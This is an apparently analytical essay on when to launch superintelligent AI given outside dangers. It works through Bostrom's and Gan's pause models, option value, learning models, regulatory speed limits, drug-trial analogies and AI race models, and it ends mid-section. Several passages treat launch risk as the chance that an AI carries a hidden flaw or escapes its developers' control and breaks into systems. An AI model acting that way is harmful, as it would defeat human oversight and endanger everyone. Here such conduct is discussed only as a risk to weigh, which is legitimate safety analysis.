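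Before they arrive, both kinds are a reason to wait. Suppose that in each year there is a chance $a$ that a countermeasure ends the outside danger for good. Humanity could then take as long as it needed to make the launch safe, and would avoid almost the whole launch risk $q$. This adds $aq$ to the yearly benefit of waiting, so the accepted risk becomes

$$q^* = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + k + a}.$$

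If the countermeasure instead removes a fraction $f$ of the launch risk, the extra benefit is $faq$ and the accepted risk is

$$q^* = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + k + fa}.$$

The chance of a countermeasure therefore lowers the accepted launch risk, as faster safety research does. With a background hazard of 2 percent, a 10 percent yearly chance of a countermeasure lowers the accepted risk from 16.7 to 9.1 percent if the countermeasure would end the outside danger, and to 11.8 percent if it would halve the launch risk.

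A launch date calculated in a way that ignores possible countermeasures to the outside danger is too early if there is a good chance that they will arrive. A decision-maker may be able to raise that chance by funding them, and reducing the danger directly might be better than launching a risky AI in response to it.

### Bostrom's pause after the AI is ready

The rate of safety progress can also change while people wait, as in Bostrom's model, which adds a deliberate pause before launch. Depending on the scenario, the AI becomes ready in 0, 5, 10 or 20 years, and the launch risk falls by 5 or 10 percent a year until then.

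Progress then comes in a burst at the start of the pause and slows later. The table shows Bostrom's assumptions for one scenario, in which the AI is ready now and carries a 50 percent launch risk. The accepted risks come from his formula with a 3 percent discount rate and a life twice as good after the launch, but without the small reduction for risk aversion.

| Part of the pause | Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch risk at the end | Accepted risk |
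|---|---|---|---|
| Months 0 to 3.6 | 70% | 35% | 3% |
| The following year | 25% | 26% | 12% |
| The next five years | 5% | 20% | 37% |
| After 6.3 years | 2% | keeps falling slowly | 53% |

During the year of 25 percent progress, the launch risk stays far above the accepted 12 percent, so it makes sense to keep working. When progress slows to 5 percent a year, the accepted risk jumps to 37 percent, so the launch risk of 26 percent is low enough to launch. The best pause therefore ends when progress slows, after 1.3 years. Many other starting risks lead to the same date. In Bostrom's results for this scenario, the best pause is 1.3 years for starting risks of 20 or 50 percent and 6.3 years for 80, 95 or 99 percent.

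Bostrom finds that if the decision-maker can also speed up the work before the pause, rushing that work is often best. In one scenario, the AI would normally be ready in five years, and the launch risk would fall by 5 percent a year until then. From a starting risk of 50 percent, the best plan is to finish the AI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years before it would normally have been ready. This plan lets researchers reach the period of fast progress sooner, and fewer people die in the meantime.

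The result depends on the burst of progress that Bostrom assumes, and Gan's model gives a different answer. Gan studies the 18 months in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if the lab never slows down. The net benefit of a month's pause is

$$v = mA - w,$$

where $m$ is the safety knowledge gained in that month, $A$ is the total hazard still to come and $w$ is the hazard from operating the current model during the pause. At the start, $m$ is 0.086, $A$ is 1.386 and $w$ is only 0.002, so a month's pause removes about 0.117 of cumulative hazard. The benefit shrinks as the AI improves and turns negative after 15.9 months. By then the lab is operating a dangerous model while it waits, and there is little hazard left for new knowledge to reduce.

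In Gan's main scenario, a year-long pause works best at the beginning. If the lab moves its research computing to safety during the pause, the chance of catastrophe drops from 75 to 15 percent. Pausing later is no better even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the 18 months. If half of what researchers learn also becomes obsolete as the models improve, the best start moves to month 9.2, when a pause lowers the chance of catastrophe to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. The case for a late pause is strongest if studying weak models teaches researchers little about strong ones.

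### When mortality changes during the pause

Bostrom then lets people's yearly chance of dying change when the AI becomes ready. In one case the chance falls from 1 in 40 to 1 in 1,400, the level he expects after a successful launch. In another it doubles to 1 in 20. The table gives the best pauses for the scenario where the AI is ready now.

| Mortality during the pause | Discount rate | Pause from 5% | Pause from 20% | Pause from 50% | Pause from 80% |
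|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1/40 | 3% | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| Rises to 1/20 | 3% | 2.9 months | 6.6 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Falls to 1/1400 | 3% | 4.9 months | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 18.0 years |
| Falls to 1/1400 | 1.5% | 1.3 years | 5.1 years | 14.9 years | 33.8 years |

The pauses change in the expected direction, but often only slightly. If the risk starts at 50 percent, doubling mortality doesn't change the best time to launch, which is still when progress slows after 1.3 years. Doubling mortality raises the highest acceptable risk during the following five years from 37 to 49 percent, but the risk at launch is 26 percent, which was already acceptable under the lower limit.

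The other cause is discounting. People in this model lose value by waiting both because they might die and because they care less about later years. With a 3 percent discount rate, doubling mortality from 2.5 to 5 percent raises the combined rate from 5.5 to 8 percent, an increase of less than half. Even if almost nobody died, most of the impatience would remain. With a 1.5 percent discount rate, a fall in mortality has a much larger effect, and the best pause starting from an 80 percent risk is more than 33 years.

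A longer wait before the AI is ready can almost eliminate the effect. If researchers have already cut the risk by 10 percent a year for 20 years, it has fallen from 50 percent to about 6 percent. With a 3 percent discount rate, the best pause is then three to four months in all three mortality cases.

Bostrom thinks that if death rates change suddenly around the time the AI becomes ready, they will probably rise. AI just short of superintelligence might help people make biological weapons, run swarms of armed drones or destabilise governments, while new medicines need years of trials before they save many lives. He sees this as another reason to keep the pause short.

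An expected fall in mortality can affect the choice of launch date before it happens. Bostrom gives the example of people becoming confident that medicine will cut age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. They might then choose to launch in 50 years, since five years at today's mortality and 45 at a tenth of it carry about the same risk of death as less than ten years at today's level. People should therefore act on a forecast of falling danger immediately, although a forecast of rising danger only requires them to be ready.

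The commenter DaystarEld objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely an anti-ageing breakthrough is. Bostrom models safety progress in detail and concedes that effective anti-ageing treatment could delay the best launch date considerably, but he considers this possibility only in a separate test of the results. He leaves it out of his main tables, which amounts to giving it no chance. Another commenter replied that the separate test does answer the objection. The test shows what would happen after a breakthrough, but not how long to wait for one. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would favour a later launch, but gave no probability.

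The formula for countermeasures gives a rough idea of how much this omission matters. In Bostrom's basic timing model, suppose there is a chance $a$ each year of a treatment that lowers everyone's mortality to 1 in 1,400 without superintelligence. People who care only about their own life expectancy would then have no need to launch. The accepted risk becomes

$$q^* = \frac{\lambda-\mu}{\lambda+k+a}.$$

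With 10 percent yearly safety progress, a 1 percent yearly chance of a treatment lowers the accepted risk from 19 to 17 percent. A 5 percent yearly chance, which gives a 63 percent chance within 20 years, lowers it to 13 percent. If the launch risk starts at 50 percent, this lengthens the wait from 9.4 to 12.5 years. The objection therefore matters mainly to someone who is optimistic about medicine. The calculation also favors the objection by assuming that the treatment would reach everyone at once.

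### Cyber defence and the months before open models catch up

Some cybersecurity dangers are already predictable, because the strongest AI models often appear first in closed form. Their developers control who may use them and can block dangerous requests. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, reach a similar level some months later. Attackers can then use abilities that only approved customers had before.

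Estimates of the delay vary. In October 2026, *Open-weight models*, a tracking page by the research group Epoch AI, put it at six to seven months for cyber abilities. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. On general ability, Epoch AI measured an average gap of about four months from January 2026.

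Releasing an open model can suddenly raise the background hazard. Nobody can reverse that rise by withdrawing the model, so the hazard falls only if defenders act to reduce it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* explains that no lab can enforce safeguards on a model once people have downloaded it. It also describes an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or the biology tasks with possible military uses.

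Some developers therefore give defenders access first. For example, Anthropic's announcement of its November 2026 models describes one version for general use, with strong cybersecurity safeguards, and another, Claude Mythos 5.2, that cybersecurity organisations can apply to use. Defenders can use such a model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have a comparable one. These repairs lower the background hazard by leaving criminals and hostile governments fewer weaknesses to exploit. They may also lower the launch risk of later models, since an AI that escaped its developers' control could break into fewer systems.

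Early access also weakens the timing models' assumption that an AI can protect people only after its general release. A limited release can provide some of the protection while exposing the world to less of the risk. The developer can then wait longer before a general release, as long as the approved users keep the model secure.

The value of the head start depends on how quickly defenders work. Suppose they need ten months to repair the weaknesses that a new model can find. Attackers then have three and a half months to exploit the remaining weaknesses if open models catch up after six and a half months, or six months if open models catch up after four. According to The Decoder, the AI Security Institute warned that the shrinking gap leaves defenders less time to prepare for new types of attack.

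Security fixes can also help attackers for a while. An October 2026 report by Epoch AI describes how the open model GLM 5.3 turned fixes for the Firefox web browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users, so anyone could study a fix to find the flaw in the old version. Publishing a fix this way raises the danger briefly before lowering it, and the benefit depends on how quickly users receive the update.

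Some people think the head start is already too short to be useful. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was making cyber threats faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks the agencies believe that governments and companies can no longer keep powerful offensive abilities away from malicious users, and agrees with them. This is a strong objection to relying on restricted access as a permanent barrier, but a weaker one to using it to gain a few months for repairs.

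If defenders finish their repairs within a few months, each new open model causes a short peak in danger, and people should usually wait for it to pass. But new models arrive often, and if the next one appears before defenders have dealt with the last, the peaks overlap and the danger stays high. For a launch decision, this is much closer to the case of the permanent jump than to that of the two dangerous years.

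## The case for holding out: irreversible choices and the value of learning

The formulas for accepted risk treat the launch risk as a known number that falls on a known schedule. In practice, a developer who puts the risk at 20 percent may mean that there is a one-in-five chance the AI has a hidden flaw. A year of study might show whether it does. The developer could then launch the AI if it is sound and hold it back if it is flawed, an option that launching today would give up.

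Option value is what people gain by keeping an irreversible choice open until they know more. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area. Nobody can restore the area once it is developed, but a planner who waits can still develop it later. A planner who compares only average costs and benefits will develop too readily, because that comparison leaves out what they would learn by waiting. Claude Henry (1974) reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* and called it the irreversibility effect.

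### A two-period example

Suppose a successful launch is worth 100, the world without a launch is worth 50 and a catastrophe is worth nothing. The AI has a 20 percent chance of a flaw that would make a launch catastrophic. Launching now is worth 80 on average, compared with 50 for never launching. But if a year of tests would reveal any flaw, waiting is worth 90, from an 80 percent chance of 100 and a 20 percent chance of 50. The extra 10 comes from being able to hold back if the tests find a flaw.

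If people could undo a bad launch and return to the world worth 50, launching immediately would be worth 90, the same as waiting, so they would have no reason to wait. Waiting is worth only 85 if the tests find just half of all flaws, and the tests add no value if nobody would act on the results.

Outside danger counts against waiting. Let $h$ be the chance that some other disaster destroys everything during the year. With perfect tests, waiting is worth $90(1-h)$, which drops below 80 once $h$ exceeds 11 percent. More generally, let $B$ be the value of a successful launch, $N$ the value of the world without one and $s$ the share of flaws that the tests find. Waiting is better if

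$$(1-h)\left[(1-q)B + qsN\right] > (1-q)B,$$

so the accepted risk satisfies

$$\frac{q^*}{1-q^*} = \frac{h}{1-h}\cdot\frac{B}{sN}.$$

| Chance of an outside disaster during the year | Accepted risk if tests find every flaw | Accepted risk if tests find half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| 2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 18.2% | 30.8% |

The accepted risk rises with outside danger, as it does in Bostrom's and Binder's models. Safety research makes no progress in this example, so the whole benefit of waiting comes from information. The case for holding out is therefore that the accepted risk is low to begin with if a year's wait would teach people a lot, even though outside danger raises it.

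The formula also depends on $N$, the value of the fallback if people find a flaw. Halving $N$ has the same effect as halving the quality of the tests. With Bostrom's figures, a successful launch gives 1,400 years of life and the fallback gives 40. At the current death rate of about 0.76 percent a year, the accepted risk is then 21 percent even with perfect tests, because learning that the AI is flawed saves so little. But developers who found a flaw would probably try to repair it. If the repaired AI raised the fallback to 1,000 years, the accepted risk would be about 1 percent. Option value is therefore much larger when people can fix the flaws they find than when they can only cancel the launch.

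Outside disasters and ordinary deaths during a delay are also irreversible. The formula already counts these losses in $h$, so the permanence of a failed launch isn't enough to justify waiting.

### How a hazard enters the standard option model

Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel (1986) studied a continuous version of this choice in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*. A company can pay a fixed cost $I$, once and at any time, for a project whose value $V$ rises and falls unpredictably. For plausible inputs, they found that the company should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made the model standard with their 1994 textbook *Investment under Uncertainty*.

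Suppose $V$ has an average growth rate (drift) of $\alpha$ and a yearly volatility of $\sigma$, and the company discounts the future at rate $r$. Suppose also that a disaster with hazard rate $\lambda$ would destroy the opportunity. If $F(V)$ is the value of the option to invest, then while the company waits,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2V^2F''(V) + \alpha VF'(V) - (r+\lambda)F(V) = 0.$$

The hazard appears only in the sum $r+\lambda$, so an 8 percent hazard has the same effect as being 8 percentage points more impatient. The solution has the form $F = AV^\beta$, where $\beta$ is the positive root of

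$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\beta(\beta-1) + \alpha\beta = r+\lambda.$$

At the value $V^*$ where the company should invest, the option must be worth exactly what investing gives, so $F(V^*) = V^* - I$. The slopes must match as well, so $F'(V^*) = 1$, or the company could do better by investing slightly earlier or later. Together, these conditions give

$$\frac{V^*}{I} = \frac{\beta}{\beta-1}.$$

With zero drift, 20 percent volatility and a 4 percent discount rate, $\beta$ is 2 when there is no hazard, so benefits must be twice the cost to justify a launch. A hazard of 8 percent a year raises $\beta$ to 3 and lowers the required ratio to 1.5. A hazard of 20 percent raises $\beta$ to 4 and lowers the ratio to 1.33. The ratio approaches 1 as the hazard grows but never falls below it. A higher hazard therefore shrinks the premium people should demand before giving up the option to wait, but it cannot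 justify a launch with a negative expected value.

For an AI launch, $V$ is the expected benefit $(1-q)B$. Zero drift means that people don't expect the launch to become safer, although new evidence keeps changing their estimate. $I$ is the value of the life people would otherwise have had, which they give up whether the launch succeeds or fails. The standard model holds $I$ fixed, but a danger that could kill everyone before a launch lowers it. If each year of life without the AI is worth 1, $I$ equals $1/(r+\lambda)$, which falls from 25 with no hazard to 8.3 with a hazard of 8 percent a year.

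The table assumes that a successful launch is worth 100 and ends the danger.

| Hazard per year | Required ratio of benefit to cost | Value of life without the AI | Accepted risk if that value stayed at 25 | Accepted risk if it falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 25.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 8% | 1.50 | 8.3 | 63% | 88% |
| 20% | 1.33 | 4.2 | 67% | 94% |

With the cost fixed at 25, the accepted risk cannot exceed 75 percent, because at that level the launch has an expected value of zero. Once the hazard also reduces the value of life without the AI, the accepted risk exceeds that limit. A launch that was too risky to accept can then become worthwhile even though its own risk has not fallen.

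What matters, then, is what the outside danger threatens. A war that wrecked the chip factories but left most people alive would destroy the opportunity and little else, so it should only shrink the premium for waiting. The same is true if the opportunity could disappear because a rival might launch first, provided that the rival's launch did no other harm. A pandemic that could kill everyone reduces both the premium and the value of the alternative. (Binder's model treats the war and the pandemic alike.)

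Hazards of 8 and 20 percent are also far higher than most estimates of extinction risk. At a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the required ratio is still 1.98, and the accepted risk rises only from 50 to 52 percent.

### Learning by waiting

In the option models, evidence arrives while people wait, but its source is unspecified. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that time alone provides it. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If there is a disaster, meaning that the new technology turns out to have very harmful uses, some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back.

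If a disaster is coming, it strikes at a constant rate $\nu$, so each quiet year is evidence that none is coming. The probability $p$ of an eventual disaster therefore falls according to

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\nu p(1-p).$$

In the main example, the probability $p$ that a disaster is coming starts at 20 percent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, $p$ falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 it is about 3 percent. A sector should adopt the technology when the extra output exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it. Half of the sectors using it would be stuck after a disaster, and the damage would range from one to five times a sector's output.

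The best plan is to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the least dangerous sectors. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, compared with 2 percent for the old one, and almost 60 years if the new technology improves by 3.8 percent.

In the most dangerous sectors, the better technology spreads more slowly, partly because the damage grows with the technology's power. Growth of 3.8 percent also almost cancels the 4 percent discount rate, so benefits in the distant future count nearly as much as benefits today, and a delay of a few decades sacrifices little of their total value. Under the same formula, the safest sector adopts the faster-growing technology after about 9 years, compared with 18 for the slower one. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster growth speeds up adoption where the damage would be smaller than the output.

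Their model has no outside danger, but one is easy to add. A 1 percent yearly chance of a catastrophe that would end the whole economy, whichever technology it used, has the same effect as raising the discount rate from 4 to 5 percent. Full adoption then takes about 36 years instead of 43 with the slower-growing technology, and about 32 years instead of 59 with the faster-growing one. This small hazard nearly halves the longest wait and removes the odd result that the faster-growing technology takes longer to adopt, because people who may not survive to enjoy the distant future have less reason to protect it. If the technology also reduced the hazard, they should adopt it even sooner.

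The weak point in applying this to superintelligence is the assumption that people learn about the risk from years without a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. That is plausible for disinformation or cyberattacks, which people can study using existing AI. But if a flaw appears only in an AI far more capable than any that people have run, they learn very little about it from years without a disaster.

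### Learning by doing

Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption. In his model, people discover harms only by using the technology, so they learn nothing about them by waiting. The more widely they use it, the more likely they are to discover its harms.

The model has two periods. In each, full adoption brings a benefit $b$ and, if the technology is harmful, a larger damage $d$. People give the second period a weight of $\delta$. If they can withdraw the technology after finding that it is harmful, they should adopt it fully as long as the probability of harm is below

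$$\frac{(1+\delta)b}{d+\delta b}.$$

(The 2024 manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, but the plus sign follows from its own expression for expected welfare.) If $b$ is 1, $d$ is 5 and $\delta$ is 0.9, the limit is 32 percent. Without learning, the limit would be 20 percent, where the expected damage equals the benefit. At a 30 percent chance of harm, people should therefore accept an expected loss in the first period to find out whether the technology is safe to keep.

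The result changes if adoption is irreversible. The table gives the best level of adoption in the first period with the same numbers.

| Chance that the technology is harmful | No learning | Use reveals harm, reversible | Use reveals harm, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | full | full | full |
| 15% | full | full | 73% |
| 22% | none | full | 44% |
| 30% | none | full | none |

At 15 percent, people would adopt the technology everywhere if they had no way to learn. The prospect of learning makes them hold some of it back to limit the damage they could be stuck with. At 22 percent, they would avoid the technology if they had no way to learn, but the prospect of learning makes a partial trial worthwhile.

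Gans mainly has in mind harms such as job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his argument, adds disruption to education and notes that such harms are hard to assess without real deployment. The argument is persuasive for these cases, because society survives such harms and can respond to what it learns. It doesn't carry over to a launch that might kill everyone, because if it did, nobody would be left to use what the launch revealed. The argument could still support releasing weaker AIs early, if their failures would be limited and would resemble those of stronger ones.

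*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a company that can deploy an AI system fully now, run a small trial or wait. Greater uncertainty about future AI makes waiting and running a trial more valuable, but not immediate deployment. A trial is better than waiting only if what the company learns is worth more than the trial costs. The paper also repeats a warning from the management literature that a staged decision counts as a real option only if the possible loss is limited and someone can still decline to go further. A small trial of a dangerous AI fails the first condition if the AI could escape the trial.

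### Why a speed limit gives the best guarantee

We can learn some things about a technology only by waiting and others only by using it, and a side effect may become visible only after several years of large-scale use. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both kinds of learning in one model. A company decides how far to scale up a technology that may be beneficial or harmful, and it can never scale back down. It learns at least as much as the regulator does, but the regulator doesn't know what else the company has learned. The company is also more willing to take risks than society is, because it bears less of the harm or takes more of the gain.

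The regulator could tax the technology, fix a permanent ceiling or do something more complicated. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case result. The limit caps how far the company may scale the technology by each date. The regulator adjusts the cap as its own evidence comes in, setting it at the level it would choose if it ran the project itself.

To see why the cap works, suppose the company knows nothing the regulator doesn't. No rule can then do better than the path the regulator would choose for itself, so no rule can guarantee a better outcome than that path. Now suppose the company knows more. If it wants to go faster, the cap holds it to the regulator's path. If it goes slower than the cap allows, it has either seen something worrying or wants to keep its options open in case bad news arrives. Society has more to lose from harm than the company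 does, so it also benefits when the company chooses to slow down. The company's private knowledge can therefore only improve the outcome.

Taxes don't offer the same protection. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, studied a simpler model in which a company learns only by developing the technology. In the worst case without a firm limit, each step without a disaster makes the company just optimistic enough to take another, even though the regulator would stop if it held the same beliefs. The resulting losses to society have no upper bound. This pattern is most likely when harm comes as a rare, extreme event, such as a pandemic caused by biotechnology, because the technology looks safe until the event happens.

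The speed limit has another advantage when governments cannot bind their successors. Among the rules with the best worst-case guarantee, it is the only one a regulator would never have reason to replace partway through. A fixed launch date lacks this property if evidence could make people regret it.

The 2026 model leaves out background hazard, which would act like impatience. A regulator who might not survive to use next year's evidence gains less by waiting for it, so the cap should rise faster in a dangerous world and more slowly once a countermeasure to the hazard arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that a speed limit is still best if time also lets people develop protections against the technology itself, with the cap set to account for those protections.

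The proof doesn't determine how high the cap should be. To the authors, the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments now seems premature, because stronger AI systems have not caused significant harm and developers have learned a great deal by scaling them. This is fair evidence for learning by doing with the models of the past three years. It is weaker evidence about the next step, because the authors warned in their earlier paper about this kind of run without disasters.

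### Bostrom's safety tests

The safety tests in Bostrom's fuller model let people learn about the launch risk as well as reduce it. When the AI becomes ready, its launch risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, and nobody knows which. Safety research then lowers the risk on the same schedule as in his model of a pause.

The developers run a test each time research cuts the risk by another 20 percent of its current level. The AI fails with probability $r$, the launch risk at that moment, and otherwise passes. The developers then use Bayes' rule to update how likely they think each possible risk level is, giving more weight to lower risks after a pass and to higher risks after a fail.

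At the start, the average risk is 50 percent. Research brings it down to 40 percent by the first test, which comes after about two months if the AI is ready now. If the AI passes, the estimate falls to 24 percent, and if it fails, the estimate rises to 64 percent. A second pass about five months later lowers the estimate to 13 percent, while research alone would have lowered it to 32 percent. But Bostrom notes that the tests can pick out a terrible system but usually cannot tell a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

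Suppose the AI is ready now and later progress is 5 percent a year. Unlike a fixed date, the best testing policy leads to a longer wait on average when the true starting risk is higher. The average wait is 1.4 years if that risk was 1 percent, 4.9 years if it was 50 percent and 8.9 years if it was 99 percent.

The next table compares this policy with the best fixed pause for people who start with the same uncertainty but run no tests.

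| Years until the AI is ready | Yearly progress before the AI is ready and later in the pause | Average pause without tests | Average pause with tests | Risk at launch without tests | Risk at launch with tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| 0 | 10% | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4% | 16.9% |
| 5 | 10% | 1.5 years | 3.0 years | 15.1% | 11.5% |
| 20 | 10% | 0.3 years | 0.25 years | 4.2% | 4.2% |

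Being able to learn can also shorten the wait. In the second row, tests cut the average pause by about two years, because people no longer have to delay a safe AI in case it is dangerous. They accept a slightly higher average risk in return. Tests raise expected welfare in all eight of Bostrom's scenarios, but by less than 4 percent. Bostrom says the gains are small partly because he assumed the tests were rare and insensitive, and adds that real tests might also show researchers what to work on.

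Under a testing policy, a rise in outside danger should lower the amount of reassurance people need before launching, rather than move the date as it would in a model with a fixed launch date. They might launch after one passed test instead of two, but would still hold back an AI that kept failing. That restraint depends on decision-makers being willing and able to respond to bad results, which Bostrom calls crucial to the value of testing.

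### Drug approval as a precedent

Drug regulators already make a smaller version of this choice. Patients die while a trial continues, but early approval may give them a drug that doesn't work and has harmful side effects. Gans mentions drug testing as an example of learning before adoption. Researchers have also calculated how the standard of evidence for approving a drug should change with the danger of waiting.

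A common standard for drug trials allows a false-positive rate of 2.5 percent, meaning that an ineffective drug has a 2.5 percent chance of passing. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat (2019) looked for the rate that would minimise the expected harm to patients. They used Bayesian decision analysis to weigh two possible mistakes, approving an ineffective drug and rejecting an effective one, by their probability and the harm they would do. They estimated that harm from data on how much death and disability each disease causes in the United States.

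For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and had no effective treatment, the best false-positive rate was 23.9 to 27.8 percent, about ten times the usual standard. For prostate cancer, which is much less deadly, the best rate was 1.2 to 1.5 percent, stricter than the usual standard. The usual fixed threshold was therefore too cautious for pancreatic cancer and too lax for prostate cancer.

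Shomesh Chaudhuri, Lo and colleagues (2020) applied the method to epidemics in *Bayesian Adaptive Clinical Trials for Anti-Infective Therapeutics During Epidemic Outbreaks*. A long trial does more harm during an epidemic because the disease spreads in the meantime. For a COVID-19 outbreak in which each patient infected two others and 0.1 percent of people were infected at the start, the best false-positive rate was 7.1 percent for a treatment and 13.6 percent for a vaccine. For more infectious and deadlier epidemics, the best trials were smaller and had higher false-positive rates.

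These percentages are false-positive rates, the chance that a bad drug passes, whereas a launch risk is the chance that the AI about to be launched is bad. To convert one to the other, we need to know what share of candidates are good. For example, if half of all drugs work and trials detect 90 percent of those, a false-positive rate of 2.5 percent means that about 3 percent of approved drugs don't work, and a rate of 25 percent means that about 22 percent don't.

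The results support Bostrom's claim that a deadlier status quo justifies accepting more risk, and they are based on measured death rates instead of guesses about superintelligence. But drug regulators can estimate how many drugs work from a long record of earlier trials, and no such record exists for superintelligence. Regulators can also withdraw a harmful drug when only some patients have taken it. A failed launch would leave no one to withdraw the AI, so its developers should demand stronger evidence than a drug regulator would when waiting is equally dangerous.

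## The case that rivals' danger is not background

All the models so far take the background hazard as given. That is reasonable for asteroids and natural pandemics, but not for danger that comes from other AI developers. A developer who launches sooner to escape a reckless rival gives that rival a reason to launch sooner too. Each then faces a higher hazard and accepts still more risk, although nothing outside the race has changed.

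In the earlier example, the background hazard is 2 percent a year, a launch today carries a 20 percent risk and $k$ is 0.1. In Binder's model, a developer who takes that hazard as given launches in just under two years, with an 80 percent chance of success. Suppose that 1.8 points of the 2 percent come from AI developers rushing one another. If they all slowed down, the hazard would drop to 0.2 percent, and they would wait 23 years, launch at a 2 percent risk and have a 94 percent chance of success. A lone developer is right to take the 2 percent as given, since it cannot do better than 80 percent while the others carry on, but the developers as a group could lower the hazard and should not treat it as fixed.

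### What a rival's launch adds to the hazard

A small extension of Binder's model shows when a rival is a reason to hurry. Suppose the rival has a constant chance $\theta$ of launching each year, and that its AI would carry a launch risk of $q_R$. Suppose also that the developer wants humanity to survive with a working superintelligence and doesn't mind who builds it. If the rival gets there first, the chance of success is $1-q_R$ instead of $1-q$, a loss of $q_R-q$. Waiting therefore pays while

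$$kq > \lambda(1-q) + \theta(q_R-q),$$

which gives an accepted risk of

$$q^* = \frac{\lambda+\theta q_R}{\lambda+\theta+k}.$$

A developer who regards a rival's success as no better than a catastrophe loses the whole $1-q$ when the rival launches first. For that developer, the rival's launch acts like any other hazard, and the accepted risk is $(\lambda+\theta)/(\lambda+\theta+k)$. The table assumes an ordinary hazard of 0.1 percent a year, a $k$ of 0.1 and a 10 percent chance each year that the rival launches.

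| The developer's situation | Accepted risk |
|---|---|
| No rival | 1% |
| A rival whose AI is always exactly as safe | 1% |
| A rival who would launch at a 20% risk | 10% |
| A rival who would launch at a 50% risk | 25% |
| Any rival, if only the developer's own success counts | 50% |

A fast rival does not justify deploying sooner if its AI is as safe as the developer's own. The risk the developer accepts rises only if the rival is more reckless or the developer badly wants to win, and wanting to win has the larger effect.

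Binder argued in 2021 that most actors face more hazards than humanity as a whole does, because they care more about their own survival, or the survival of their ideals, than about humanity's. A government threatened by nuclear war might put the danger to itself at 1 percent a year and accept a 9 percent risk from launching an AI, when humanity should accept only 1 percent.

Binder warned that publishing a safety technique could therefore increase existential risk if it made an AI safe enough for such a government to launch but not safe enough for everyone else. Suppose the launch risk is 16 percent, and the government would wait almost six years for it to fall to 9 percent. If someone publishes a technique that halves the risk, the government launches immediately at 8 percent. People then face a risk only one percentage point lower than if the government had waited. Publishing the technique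 would make them worse off if a treaty or a more careful developer would have intervened during those six years.

### The Armstrong model

Most formal work on AI races starts from *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, each team chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI works as intended. The team with the highest capability minus $s$ finishes first, so a team can make up for weaker technology by taking fewer precautions. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ measures the enmity between the teams.

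Consider two teams who know that one has a lead of $\Delta$ in capability. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the follower can win only by going slightly below $s-\Delta$, which is then its chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth $(1-e)s$ to the follower. The follower therefore holds back as long as

$$s-\Delta \le (1-e)s, \qquad\text{or}\qquad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

A leader who took more precautions than this would lose the race. With a lead of 0.2 and the greatest possible enmity, the highest safety level the leader can choose is 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.4, the chance of disaster is 50 percent, and if it is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

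The paper finds that extra teams and extra enmity can increase the danger. It also finds that the danger grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities, since a leader who knows that a rival is close behind has to give up more safety to stay ahead. This last result depends on the teams choosing their safety levels only once, so that they cannot see a rival slow down and then do the same.

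### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that respond to each other over time. Each firm can set its speed of development anywhere from a complete pause to full speed, and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the preparedness of institutions, rises at a fixed fraction $g$ of full speed. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. If that firm goes above it, both firms face the same hazard, and a disaster permanently ends the profits of both.

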